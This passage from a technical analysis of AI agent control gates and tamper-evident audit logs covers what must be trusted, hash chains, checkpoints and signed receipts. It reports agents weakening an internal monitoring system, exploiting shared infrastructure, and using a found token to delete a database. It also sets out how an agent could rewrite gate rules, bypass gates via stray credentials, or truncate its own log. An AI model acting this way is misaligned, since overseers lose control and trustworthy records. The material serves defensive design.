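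The wording of the deletion promise matters just as much. If the firm had promised that "no production volume is deleted without approval", an engineer who approved everything could not break that promise. The approver would then no longer be part of the trusted computing base, even though the volumes would be no safer.

Changing the design can sometimes remove the need to trust a component. The tool is in the deletion column because it could send the provider a command that names any volume. In *Faramesh*, a design that authorises each agent action just before it runs, Fatmi (2026) recommends issuing a credential only after the gate has approved an action, and limiting the credential to that action. If the broker issues a token that works only on volume 17, a faulty tool can still destroy that volume but can't affect anything else. The promise then depends on the provider to enforce the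 token's limits. This is reasonable because the firm already relied on the provider to keep its volumes.

The table only identifies the parts that matter. Whether they work is a separate question, for testing, proofs and attestation.

### Five published lists

Several agent control designs include an explicit list of trusted parts. The lists' contents depend heavily on how far each designer traced the system's dependencies.

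- Trinity, the design in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, has five trusted parts: a parser for proposed actions, a policy engine, a component that labels data and checks where it flows, the tool adapters, and an append-only log.
- Faramesh has three: the code that puts requests into a standard form, the decision engine and the log.
- PunkGo, the kernel in *Right to History*, includes its log, the component that produces proofs from it, a checker for each agent's permissions, a validator for submitted data, and a ledger of "energy", an allowance that agents spend on actions.
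- Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, a proposal for a control layer above Linux or Windows, include the policy engine, permission checks, the layer that mediates tool calls, sandbox controls, the audit system and the code that manages state.
- CONTINUITY has the longest list. Besides the verifier and the components that finally carry out effects, it covers the configuration: who may issue which kind of statement, which component performs which stage, the digests of tool descriptions, the current policy, and the keys with their replacement and withdrawal.

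All five leave the language model out. They differ more on the parts around it.

| Design | Tools | Adapters | Log | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Not listed | Inside | Inside | Tools do what the adapters ask |
| Faramesh | Outside | Translation before the gate is inside | Inside | Whatever executes actions obeys the gate |
| PunkGo | Outside | None, since agents report their own results | Inside | Agents respect refusals and report truthfully |
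| Agent Operating Systems | Not listed, but run in sandboxes | Inside, as part of mediation | Inside | Classifiers that the policy consults are right |
| CONTINUITY | Final executors inside | Outside, with independent checks | Only the ledger of used permits is listed | Directories and other validators are truthful |

Fatmi excludes tool implementations from the trusted computing base but, a line earlier, assumes that execution endpoints obey the gate's decisions. These positions conflict under the component test. An endpoint that ignores a refusal breaks the central promise that no unauthorised action runs, so it must be trusted. The design later requires tools to reject any call without a valid permit, but its implementation notes describe that check as extra protection that isn't needed for correctness. The notes rely instead on withholding credentials until the gate approves the call.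 In that case, the component that issues credentials must be trusted, and it is also missing from Fatmi's list of trusted components.

Fatmi's bypass tests have the same limitation. In 10,000 direct calls to a tool, and another 10,000 through a different client library, no action ran without a permit. But the test used an executor built to reject such calls, so it shows only that an endpoint designed to enforce permits does so. Fatmi also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which is harder to interpret. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that execute without a valid permit, so read literally, the figure means about one attempt in 1,400 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but that doesn't explain why any of them executed.

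PunkGo goes further in leaving tools out, because its kernel executes nothing. An agent runs a command or writes a file itself and then submits a description of what it did. The kernel checks the description's format and the agent's permissions, but not whether the description is true. This suits the design's purpose, which is to keep a tamper-evident history of who claimed what, but it doesn't protect the firm's volumes. If an agent deletes a production volume and then reports it, the kernel refuses the action only after the volume is gone.

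The kernel also writes no log entry for an action outside the agent's permissions. If an agent honestly reported a forbidden deletion, the log would not record it, and the deletion would be a silent failure unless the firm collected other evidence. *Right to History* describes this omission as a deliberate trade-off and argues that each attempt uses energy, which discourages an agent from probing its limits. However, the published procedure checks permissions before it calculates energy use, so a forbidden attempt appears to use none. An optional extension logs refusals, and it would be worth having for most firms.

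Under Trinity's main theorem, nothing the model outputs can cause a denied action to execute if the authorisation function is correct, deterministic and free of language models, and if every action passes through it. The theorem covers the decision, but protecting a real volume also requires the adapter to translate the approved action faithfully and the tool to carry out exactly that action. Trinity's list of trusted components includes the adapter but omits the tool. A deletion tool that reads an empty region field as "all regions" could destroy production even when the authorisation function works correctly.

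**Adapters.** Faramesh turns different phrasings of the same request into one standard form, so that an agent can't get around a rule by rewording. In a published example, three versions of an email request reduce to the same form and fingerprint. One version has its fields in a different order, and another has a stray space and an extra "meta" field, which the translation drops.

Dropping the field is correct only if the mail tool ignores it. If the tool acts on it, the firm has the blind-copy bug again. So the translator's judgement about which differences matter is part of the trusted base for every promise in the table. Faramesh also accepts requests written as ordinary sentences, such as an instruction to deploy a service to production. Turning free text into fields usually takes a language model, and a firm that used one here would be putting a model in its trusted base after all. For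 similar reasons, Liu warns against describing an adapter as "partially trusted".

CONTINUITY is the only one of the five designs that tries to remove adapters from the trusted computing base. In Zheng and Yang's example, an agent pays a merchant known by an alias, and the gate approves a payment of a fixed amount to that alias. The adapter has to replace the alias with a real bank account, but a compromised adapter substitutes the attacker's account and signs the result with its genuine key. The operation is still a permitted payment, and if the system then issues its final permit, that permit is tied to the attacker's account.

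The remedy is for a separate directory to sign a statement that the alias belongs to the account. The verifier compares this statement with the alias the adapter received and the account it substituted, and rejects the payment if they don't match. A faulty adapter can still block payments but can't redirect them. The trusted base now includes the directory instead of the adapter, because the verifier can't independently check who owns a bank account. This helps the firm if one directory serves many adapters and is easier to protect than they are.

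Zheng and Yang tested this by fault injection, which is close to automating the component test. They wrote 32 kinds of fault, such as a swapped destination or a missing source label, and tried each in four settings with 20 variations per setting, for 2,560 attacks in total. None of the attacks caused harm in the full prototype. A version with a policy gate and a final permit for the exact action, but no check on what happened in between, failed in 65.6% of the attacks. The full version also completed all 700 legitimate tasks, each of which required the adapter to replace an alias.

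The percentages depend entirely on which faults the designers chose to write, and the tests involved no language model, so 65.6% is weak evidence about real attacks. But the experiment shows that an unchecked adapter is enough to create a gap between two good controls.

**Logs.** Trinity, Faramesh, PunkGo and *Agent Operating Systems* all list the log as trusted. But the promise that no denied action runs usually doesn't depend on trusting the log, as the deletion column shows. These lists combine the trusted components for several promises. This is cautious, but it hides which components matter for which promise, which an engineer with limited time to review code would want to know.

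The log matters to prevention when the gate reads it before deciding. Faramesh uses its decision ledger to ensure that an approved action runs only once. In a test with a million copies of one request and 64 workers, the action never ran twice. If the ledger could be wrong in arbitrary ways, the record of the first run could be missing, and the action could run again. The ledger of used permits in CONTINUITY has the same role, which is why it is on that list and an ordinary log is not. Sharma and Shah recommend denying actions while the audit system is down. Under that rule, a faulty audit system can stop the agent's work, but it can't let a forbidden action through.

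All five designs depend on the operating system, but none of their lists of trusted parts includes it. Zheng and Yang assume that an attacker can't defeat all the operating-system isolation around the trusted components. *Right to History* treats anyone with administrator access to the machine as out of scope. PunkGo is meant for agents on people's own computers, but this scope excludes agents that can run commands as administrator. Such an agent could stop the kernel and rewrite its history.

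Faramesh has a local mode in which the agent and the gate typically share a host and often a process. This seems to relax the guarantees, although Fatmi writes that it doesn't. Code running in the same process can usually alter the gate's memory, so if the agent framework has a bug or loads a malicious plug-in, the gate's decisions are no longer reliable. Agent frameworks are therefore inside the trusted computing base in this mode, although the list puts them outside it.

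### Keys confined to one role

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular key signed a message, but not that the key holder was authorized to sign that kind of message. In the firm's system, the broker might accept any approval with a valid signature from one of the firm's keys. Anyone who steals the key for log entries can then sign approvals too, so two rows of the table are no longer separate.

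CONTINUITY keeps three questions apart:

- Is the signature valid for this key?
- May this key sign this type of statement, at this stage?
- Does the signed output follow from the input under the rules for that stage?

The verifier accepts an object only if it passes every check. A deployment policy fixes the order of the stages and assigns each one a component, a key and a contract that states what the component may change and what it must leave alone. The prototype has three stages. The memory stage must preserve the action, the gateway checks the action against the policy, and the adapter may replace an alias with an address.

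Zheng and Yang say that this separation closed two holes in an earlier version. One let a component in the middle of the chain create its own starting point and sign everything after it. The other left the authority claimed in the first message unlimited, because later checks only made sure that it didn't grow from there. The first message now needs a signature from a recognised entry point, and a separate authority must sign a root grant that limits it. The grant names the person, agent, task and permitted tools, limits individual fields, and sets an expiry date.

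A thief can therefore do more with some keys than with others. In the finance example, the root grant allows payments of up to 1,000,000 cents. An amount copied from an outside invoice also needs a release, which is a signed statement that this particular value may be used. Such amounts are capped at 20,000 cents.

A thief with the adapter's key can impersonate the adapter, but changing the amount would violate the adapter's contract, and changing the account would require a false statement from the directory. The release key is more valuable to a thief because its holder could vouch for an invented amount, though the payment would still have to fit within the grant. The root key removes that limit too, because its holder can write a grant for any amount, tool and task. Every later check compares the action with the grant, so all of them would pass.

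A compromised root key does more harm than a compromised stage key because it lets the attacker set the starting amount of authority, and checks that prevent authority from growing can't limit that. The harm a stolen stage key can do depends on the stage's contract. If the firm lets the adapter rewrite a destination to anything in a loosely defined set, a thief with the adapter's key can choose any destination in that set.

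The prototype relies on the firm to withdraw a stolen root key in time. Zheng and Yang leave out schemes that require several keys to sign together, but one would help here. If any two of three root keys had to sign each grant, no single stolen key could break the promise. The component test would then flag none of the three keys, so an engineer would have to list separately the three pairs that could still break the promise.

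### Tool descriptions and stray credentials

A gate often relies on what someone has written about a tool. Sharma and Shah give each tool a registry entry that lists its inputs, the permissions it needs and the class of its side effects. The gate can then let read-only tools run freely and hold destructive ones for approval.

Suppose a supplier describes its "archive volume" tool as reversible, but the tool deletes the volume after copying only part of it. The gate applies the rule for reversible actions, and the uncopied data is lost. The deletion promise therefore depended on trusting a description written by another company. In Li and colleagues' attack on IsolateGPT, a malicious description misled the planner. A false description that makes the gate apply the wrong rule is worse, because the gate was supposed to limit the damage a misled planner could do.

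CONTINUITY checks each tool's description against a stored digest. This detects a supplier's later changes to the description, but not a description that was wrong from the start. Sharma and Shah require a privileged process to classify newly discovered tools before an agent can use them. Whoever runs that process then becomes part of the trusted computing base, which is an improvement if they work for the firm and test each tool before classifying it.

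Credentials are a problem when an agent can reach them without going through the gate, as with the token at PocketOS. Zheng and Yang's formal result is that the guarantee fails for a protected effect if even one reachable path to it bypasses the final check, however good the checks on the normal path are. When they opened such a path in their prototype, 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting became harmful again, as many as for any other check they removed. Fatmi's Faramesh model excludes systems with a bypass by definition, but a firm still has to check whether its own system conforms to the model.

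Sharma and Shah say that operating-system and network controls must force every tool call through the gate, because convention alone won't. The trusted computing base therefore includes the firewall rules that block direct connections to the provider, and whoever maintains those rules. It also includes every file that contains a working key and that the agent can read. It is useful to search the agent's machine for credentials and give each one its own row in the component list, though most of these credentials should then be deleted.

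### Approvers and the screens they read

A human approver must be trusted if their approval can cause an action to be allowed. When Faramesh defers an action, for example, a person's approval can change the gate's next decision to a yes. Designers often treat the approver as a safeguard outside the system, and Fatmi puts privileged operators outside the base. Faramesh and PunkGo both evaluate the action again after approval in case the policy has changed, but this does not protect against a careless approval.

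For this test, an approver who agrees by habit counts as a component that always outputs "yes". Metere's warning about overloaded operators suggests that this is a common failure. PunkGo discourages agents from flooding the approver by deducting 20% of an action's reserved cost from the agent's budget when a person rejects the action. In one PunkGo test, an agent with a budget of 1,000 units lost 3 units for a rejected request. At that rate, the agent could make more than 300 requests before its budget ran out, and a tired approver would only have to agree once for the action to go ahead.

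The approver also depends on a screen to show what is being approved. In PunkGo, the approval interface belongs to the client layer, which is outside the trusted base and reaches the kernel only through the agent layer, also untrusted. If the screen shows "delete staging copy" while the kernel is holding a request to delete a production volume, a careful engineer will approve the wrong action. Something must also confirm that the kernel receives the answer she gave.

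Zheng and Yang suggest tying a human approval to the digest of the exact action, so that no one can swap the action afterwards. But people can't read digests, so the software that turns the action into a sentence must still be trusted. In Faramesh, one approval settles every waiting request with the same fingerprint. In a test, 500 waiting copies all received the same answer. The translation code therefore determines what counts as the action the engineer approved.

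Sharma and Shah say approvals should be narrow, expire, and add to fixed rules without replacing them. In the firm's case, a fixed rule could refuse to delete any production volume that received data in the past week, even with approval. The approver would still be part of the trusted computing base for volumes without recent data, but a careless approval could no longer destroy a live database.

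### People and models that write the rules

Trinity is designed to enforce authorisation policies that humans specify, but its list of trusted components omits those humans. They must be trusted too if the guarantee is to cover what the firm actually wants. The audit of CXI's policies suggests that even careful policy authors make mistakes that matter. Later changes to the policies must also be trusted. Zheng and Yang recommend treating every rule change as a change to security code, with a review and compatibility tests, because it changes what the gate will accept.

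If an engineer asks a language model to draft the rules and puts them into service unread, the model is the policy author and must be trusted as one. If someone reviews the draft first, the reviewer must be trusted instead, though a missing restriction is harder to spot than a wrong one. Faramesh has an "auto-promotion" mode in which a policy can change from deny to permit. The evidence that triggers this change is also part of the trusted computing base. If the trigger were a run of harmless requests, a patient attacker could supply them.

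A model can also help interpret a policy. For example, a rule that no confidential text may leave the firm requires something to decide which text is confidential. Sharma and Shah keep classifiers outside the trusted base because their outputs may be wrong or under an attacker's influence, but allow the policy engine to consult them. They explain that enforcement is deterministic with respect to the policy's outcome, but not with respect to the classifier. This is true, but it doesn't protect the firm much, because the gate reliably sends any customer record that the classifier labels "public". The classifier is therefore a trusted component for the confidentiality rule.

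*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* offers a theorem against relying on such models. If a filter decides what counts as an instruction only from the content of a text, and an attacker can write part of that text, then some attacker's text will pass as an instruction. The paper only sketches the supporting argument, which is that the attacker and the filter work with the same words, so the attacker can imitate whatever the filter has learned to accept. A filter that treated everything as data would be a counterexample, but it would also ignore the user. The proof is weaker than the practical advice, which is that information about where a text came from should reach the gate through a channel that the text's author can't write to.

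Classifiers are still useful if they can only add refusals. Suppose the gate first applies fixed rules to each email and then uses a model to check for anything suspicious. Errors by the model could block good emails or let bad ones through, but they couldn't release an email that the fixed rules forbid. The model would therefore be part of the trusted computing base only for whatever the firm relies on it to catch, not for enforcing the fixed rules.

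### Shared services and the monitor's own settings

The gate and the agent often use the same services. In the firm's system, both read the inventory, and both may depend on the same log-in service and database server. If the agent can exploit a flaw in the inventory service, it can relabel production as staging and then make a request that the gate will allow. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that models under evaluation had exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and then accessed other organisations' systems.

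Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism supports giving the gate its own copy of the inventory, which the agent can't reach. The agent then can't influence the gate through the inventory, but the firm must keep the two copies consistent. Separating the data isn't enough if the software is still shared. Faramesh can serve several companies from one control plane, and Fatmi requires that no company's decisions depend on another company's policies or records. The shared software has to enforce that separation, so a fault in it can affect every company.

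The fifth step of the component test is to ask who can change each trusted part, which a list of running software tends to leave out. Even a monitor with no bugs can detect nothing if someone has edited its settings. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

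The firm's own agent is allowed to edit a configuration file. If the gate's rules are in that file, or in another file the same permission covers, the planner can rewrite them before it asks for a deletion. The planner's entry in the deletion column then changes from "no" to "yes", even though no component has malfunctioned. The same applies to alert settings, the list of keys the broker accepts, and the script that starts the gate.

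The firm can keep those files in a repository that no agent can write to, and set the gate to start only if its settings match an approved version. The base for every promise in the table then includes the engineers who can approve a version and the repository's administrator account.

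## What tamper-evident logs and signed receipts prove

Anyone who can edit a plain log file can change the name beside a deletion or erase the entry, so the firm had to trust its log for correct attribution and a complete record. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who kept a small piece of earlier evidence detect such an edit, but doesn't prevent it. The firm then no longer has to trust the disk and everyone who can write to it. What it must trust instead depends on the mechanism.

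### Hash chains

A hash function H turns any data into a short digest, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest. A hash chain uses such a function to tie each log entry to all the entries before it. If r_i is the i-th record and h_0 is a fixed starting value, the log stores this hash next to each record:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

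Suppose the third record of a five-record log is "Alice, delete volume 17, allowed", and someone changes "Alice" to "Bob". The changed record no longer produces the stored h_3. If the editor replaces h_3 as well, h_4 no longer matches, because the log computed it from the old h_3. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute h_3, h_4 and h_5, which anyone can do because H is public and needs no key. The new chain is internally consistent but ends in a different h_5.

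A hash chain alone therefore exposes only careless edits. To catch a careful one, someone has to compare the chain with a copy of the old h_5 that the editor couldn't reach. The same comparison exposes two swapped records or one removed from the middle, but it covers only the first five records.

### Merkle trees

To check record 17 against h_600, the hash at the end of the chain, an auditor needs all 583 records that follow record 17, and the firm may not want to show her most of them. A Merkle tree greatly reduces the data needed. The log hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that a change to any record changes every hash above it, including the root.

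An auditor who holds the root of a four-record log can check record 3 with two more hashes, the hash of record 4 and the joint hash of records 1 and 2. She hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, combines the joint hash of records 1 and 2 with that, and compares the final hash with her root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs about log2(n) hashes. Ten hashes are enough for 600 entries, and 20 are enough for a million.

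A log's operator could rebuild its tree without an inconvenient entry and still prove that all the others are included, so proofs of inclusion alone can't show that nothing was removed. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore assumes that nobody trusts the logger, and requires it to prove both that an individual event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions.

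The consistency proof is also short. Suppose the auditor kept the root of the first four records and the log has since grown to six. The new root is the hash of the old root together with the joint hash of records 5 and 6. The operator sends her that joint hash, and she hashes it together with the root she kept and compares the result to the new root. If he changed any of the first four records, the two won't match.

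In Crosby and Wallach's benchmarks, the tree handled more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits a second. The design still depends on somebody auditing the log. The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A site's owner can search these logs for certificates issued in its name without permission. According to Google, every user's software can make some checks with few resources, such as verifying a proof of inclusion, but a full audit requires downloading the entire dataset, and Google expects only a few dedicated auditors to do that. A software firm with one operations agent would have to appoint its own auditor.

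### Keys that the log erases

A log can also protect its entries with a message authentication code (MAC), a digest that only someone with the secret key can compute. Someone who edits an entry without the key can't recompute the chain. But if the log always uses the same key, someone who steals the key today can rewrite last month's entries.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a cheap remedy in 1998. The log uses a new key for each entry, derives it from the old key with a one-way function, and erases the old one:

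K_(i+1) = H(K_i)

A thief who breaks in after entry 500 finds only K_501. With it he can forge entry 501 and everything later. To change entry 400 he would need K_400, which he can't get because H can't be run backwards. A second machine that the thief hasn't reached holds the first key, from which it can derive all the others and check every entry. The method also encrypts the entries, so the thief can't read the old ones. This would help the firm, whose log contains copies of emails to customers.

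The second machine becomes a trusted component. Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so the firm couldn't give the first key to a customer or a court. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter criticise such schemes because the public can't verify the logs and because the schemes need continuous support from a trusted server. Digital signatures avoid the first problem because the logger signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

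*Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces Kelsey's own warning that cryptographic audit logs only work if the logging machine is uncompromised when it writes the entries. A break-in leaves earlier entries safe but makes later ones worthless, even though they carry valid codes, and an investigator usually doesn't know when the break-in happened.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

A checkpoint is the latest hash or root of a log, with the number of entries it covers and a signature. It is useful only if it is out of reach of whoever might alter the log. A witness is an independent party that keeps checkpoints for this purpose.

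*Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a log notary, which acts as a witness for smart devices. The logging party sends the notary the hash and time of each entry. The notary builds one tree per period, such as an hour, and publishes the root. Because the notary never receives the text, the firm could use such a service without handing over its customers' emails. The firm should add random data to each entry before hashing it, since otherwise anyone with the hash could guess a short, predictable entry and test the guess against it.

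Witnesses are also the main defence against an operator who keeps two versions of the log. Suppose a firm's agent leaked a customer's data by email. The firm could show the customer a log without the email and show its insurer a log with it. Both logs would be well formed, and all proofs about them would be valid. The customer and the insurer can detect the deception by comparing checkpoints, because two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the firm signed two histories. They don't need to compare checkpoints if both require endorsement from the same witness, and that witness endorses only checkpoints consistent with the last one it saw.

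### Which attacks each mechanism exposes

| Attack | What exposes it | What must then be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | A later checkpoint, or a MAC whose key the log has erased | Whoever keeps the checkpoint or the first key |
| Reordering entries | The same | The same |
| Cutting off the end | A checkpoint that covers a removed entry | Whoever keeps it, and the process that publishes checkpoints |
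| Different logs for different readers | Comparing checkpoints | The witness, or the readers who compare |
| Never recording the event | Nothing in the log, unless the source had already numbered the event | Every component that should report events |
| Signing a false entry | Nothing in the log | The signer and everything that supplies it with facts |

Erasing keys only partly protects against someone deleting entries from the end of a log. The thief who found K_501 can delete the last 20 entries but can't write replacements, because their keys are gone. But a log that stops at entry 480 looks like the log of a machine that someone switched off. To detect the deletion, the holder of the first key has to know from another source that the log should be longer.

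In the last two rows of the table, unlike the others, the damage happens before any hashing. A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. The entry that wrongly calls volume 17 a staging volume, for example, will always pass the cryptographic checks, and only evidence from outside the log can show that it is wrong.

### CATP: recording before permission

*CATP* combines most of these mechanisms in a system for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Before a tool call, the agent's runtime invokes a hook, a small program that can block the call. The hook then works in this order:

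1. An adapter turns the call into a normalised action.
2. The hook loads the policy and applies the first rule that matches.
3. It hashes the policy and the action, writes the complete action to a separate file, and appends an entry with the decision and both hashes to a chained log.
4. It waits until both writes are on the disk.
5. It returns its decision, so the runtime can't get permission before the record exists.

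If a system records an action only after carrying it out, a crash or a full disk can leave a deletion with no entry. If it records the action first, a crash can leave an entry for a deletion that never happened, which is much less worrying. In tests, the hook blocked the action when it couldn't write to the log or to the folder for action files. Other tests simulated failed disk operations, but none cut the power to a real machine.

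The hash of the policy matters because people edit policies. If the firm tightens a rule on Tuesday, an auditor investigating a deletion from Monday needs the rule that was in force that Monday. *CATP* copies the policy's hash from the log entry into any later receipt and never recomputes it from the current file.

In eight scripted cases with the real runtimes, the target file was absent after every denied action, and every allowed action took effect. In one case, Codex edited a file as permitted but sent no event afterwards. The log therefore proved that the hook had allowed the edit, but did not record whether the edit took place.

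Recording and policy checks added a median of about 85 ms per call, measured over 200 pairs of calls on each runtime. Without them, the same hook program took a little over 140 ms, so they made it take about 60% longer. A model often takes seconds to choose its next call, so the delay would rarely be noticeable. But the tested setup could handle only about four calls a second, which could be a problem for a busy service.

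### Five receipts that contradicted the log

A receipt in *CATP* is a signed statement about one log entry. It repeats the decision, the tool, the time and the hashes of the policy and the action. The signer issues it with an export containing that day's chain up to the entry and the complete normalised action. A verifier needs the receipt, the export and the signer's public key. The key must come from a source the verifier already trusts, because a key included in the receipt would not show that its owner is allowed to sign.

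The evaluation used a test key to sign receipts with deliberate faults. Suppose the gate refused to delete a production volume and logged the refusal. A faulty or dishonest signer could issue a receipt for that entry with the decision "allow". The signature would be valid, the export intact, and the entry in its proper place in the chain. The first version of the verifier accepted such a contradiction because it never compared the receipt's decision with the entry's.

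The verifier made the same mistake with four other fields: the tool, the stated reason, the matching rule and the time. It gave the right answer in eight of 13 cases overall, and in all 13 on the same files once the five missing comparisons were added. Creating these receipts required the signing key, so an outsider couldn't have exploited the flaw. But a bug in a signing program could also produce them, and people tend to read the receipt without checking the export. The verifier was itself a trusted component, and the flaw kept it from distinguishing contradictory evidence from honest evidence.

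A consistent receipt can still be ambiguous, because the adapter normalises the action before it is hashed. A program receives its arguments as a list, and the Codex adapter joined that list into one string with spaces. The lists ["a b"] and ["a", "b"] therefore produced the same normalised action and the same hash, although the test program printed "a b" for one and "ab" for the other. No check on the receipt could tell the two apart, because it did not record where each argument ended. With a delete command, the same loss could make deleting one file called "old logs" look like deleting two files called "old" and "logs". The probe used artificial inputs, and *CATP* does not claim that an attacker could reach this flaw through the real Codex.

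The adapters also affect what an "allow" means. A rule against writing to a folder called "secrets" blocked Claude Code's file tool, which puts the path in a separate field, but not the equivalent Codex action, which puts it inside a block of patch text. *CATP* allows any action that no rule matches, the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. An "allow" can then mean either that a rule permitted the action or that no rule matched it. An auditor would use the matching-rule field to tell these apart, but it was one of the five fields that the first verifier failed to compare.

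If the hook finds no policy, it is inactive and lets calls through, so the policy file needs the same protection from the agent as the gate's other settings.

### Why a checkpoint at 400 misses a cut at 550

*CATP* tested deletion on a log of 600 entries, with checkpoints at entries 200 and 400 that an auditor kept separately. The test removed the newest entries, then ran a local check of whether the remaining chain was intact and a second check of whether the log could still reproduce the checkpoint.

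| Entries left | Local check | Check against the checkpoint at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Passes | Passes |
| 550 | Passes | Passes |
| 350 | Passes | Fails |

The local check passes every time because the start of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Each hash depends only on its own entry and the entries before it, so the hash of entry 350 is correct whether or not entry 351 existed.

Suppose a log had 600 entries and an auditor holds a checkpoint, a root computed from the first 400. If only the first 350 entries remain, nobody can rebuild that root, and the auditor can see that at least 50 entries are missing. If the first 550 remain, the first 400 still reproduce the root, and the auditor has no evidence that entries 551 to 600 existed.

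The test also changed entry 100 of the full log, and both checks detected the change. Because the chain uses no secret key, an attacker could have recomputed all the later hashes so that the log passed the local check, but it would still have failed the check against the checkpoint.

The exposed part of this log was the 200 entries since the last checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints would leave fewer entries exposed, and each takes up less than 200 bytes. But checkpoints may not be published on schedule. If the witness is unreachable for a day, or the publishing program crashes and nobody notices, a day's entries are exposed. *CATP* prepares checkpoints but doesn't include a program that publishes them regularly, so a firm that installs it and does nothing more has only the local check. Receipts help somewhat, since a customer's receipt for entry 580 would conflict with a log that ends at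 550.

### Proving that something did not happen

After an incident, engineers often want to confirm that something did not happen, for example that nothing deleted a production volume between two and three o'clock. An empty log search is weak evidence, because the relevant entries may be missing.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system meant to show whether an empty query result means that no matching records existed or that records are missing. The system carries operational data to agents that diagnose faults, and does not record the agents' own actions, but the evidence problem is the same. Each source numbers its records, groups them into batches, signs each batch and includes the hash of the previous one. A collector accepts a batch only if its number and hash follow on from the previous batch. The collector also sends signed checkpoints to separate storage. At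 each query, a verifier checks the relevant stretch of records and marks it as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap.

Because the source assigns the numbers, the collector can detect a batch lost in transit, which it couldn't do if the log numbered entries as they arrived. Signatures, hashes and checkpoints add only about 0.67 bytes per record when a batch holds 256 records.

To count as complete, a stretch of the log must have only valid signatures, an unbroken chain, no gaps in its numbering, known data formats, and a checkpoint covering its end. He and Yu prove that if a search of a complete stretch finds no matching event, the collector accepted no such event from the trusted sources. Their proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the definition. The checkpoint requirement is awkward during an incident, because no checkpoint yet covers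 the newest records.

The theorem applies only to what the sources can observe. At PocketOS, the agent found a token and called the hosting company directly. If the firm's only sources were its gate and its own servers, a search for deletions could have returned a complete but empty result even though the database had been deleted. The guarantee explicitly excludes uninstrumented code, stolen keys, compromised sources and a dishonest collector. He and Yu's prototype detected all 500 alterations to stored data that they tried, which fits their assumption that the storage is hostile and the programs around it are not.

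*CATP* makes almost the opposite assumption, that the agent is hostile and the machine it runs on is not. The four designs protect against quite different parties:

| Design | May misbehave | Has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Kelsey | The logging machine, once captured | The same machine until then, and the holder of the first key |
| Crosby and Wallach | The log's operator | The programs that submit events, and the auditors |
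| *CATP* | The agent | The runtime, hook, operating system and signing key |
| He and Yu | Storage and network | The sources, collector, checkpoint signer and verifier, and the policy on data formats |

The firm would want protection against all of these for the operations agent. It could use the hook from *CATP* and source numbering from He and Yu. It could also add a witness that endorses checkpoints, because He and Yu's checkpoints come from a collector that they already trust.

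### What a sufficient record contains

A log can pass every integrity check and still be useless to an investigator because it lacks the facts she needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an audit should reach and work back to the record. The verdict has five parts, which for a leaked email would be these:

- Action: the agent sent this text to these addresses.
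- Context: the gate had blocked an earlier draft, and an engineer approved the second one.
- Compliance: under the rules in force, this was a violation.
- Responsibility: Alice gave the task to one agent, which passed it to another, which used a supplier's mail tool.
- Integrity: nobody has altered the evidence for any of this without leaving a trace.

If a log omits the blocked first draft, the approved email looks ordinary, even though it may be a second attempt to get around a rule. A log such as PunkGo's, which omits forbidden attempts by default, would lose this information.

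Nian and colleagues also show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a production volume may be deleted only with a second engineer's approval, but the log has no field for the approver. No one can then tell from the log whether a given deletion followed the rule. Signing the entries or adding more in the same format doesn't help. Before launch, an engineer can list the facts needed to check each rule and confirm that the log has a field for each fact.

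They propose a four-level scale for integrity: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is a useful summary, but its ranking can mislead. An append-only log, as they define it, prevents anyone from deleting entries, while a hash-chained file on an ordinary disk lets anyone with write access delete entries from the end, as the *CATP* test showed. The scale also omits who holds the signing key and who keeps the checkpoints, which determines who can cheat.

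The evidence cited to show that such records are practical comes from Aegis, a gate that writes signed and chained entries. It added a median of 8.3 ms per call, a tenth of the *CATP* figure. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the *CATP* measurement includes two waits for the disk, and the published breakdown for Aegis doesn't mention any. Those waits account for some of the *CATP* delay, but they protect against losing entries in a crash, which erases anything held only in memory.

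Nian and colleagues also looked at what investigators can recover when logs are missing. One method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly under normal conditions. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method works only if someone put the signal into the text beforehand, and it can't show whether an agent followed a rule. Recovery is limited to the evidence that survives, so it can't supply a field that nobody recorded or protect an entry after the fact.

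### Who should hold the log

An agent with write access to its own log can defeat most of these defences. It can recompute a chain that uses no key, or delete every entry made since the last checkpoint. If it can also use the signing key, it can sign anything, and the log is then only the planner's own account of what it did. In the component table, the planner's entries under correct attribution and complete record would change from "no" to "yes".

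An agent can do this without being hostile. An agent told to free disk space may delete old logs, and one told to fix a failing check may edit the entry that fails. The two OpenAI agents that weakened a monitoring system were working on coding tasks at the time. A 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and colleagues is about tampering with agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their work.

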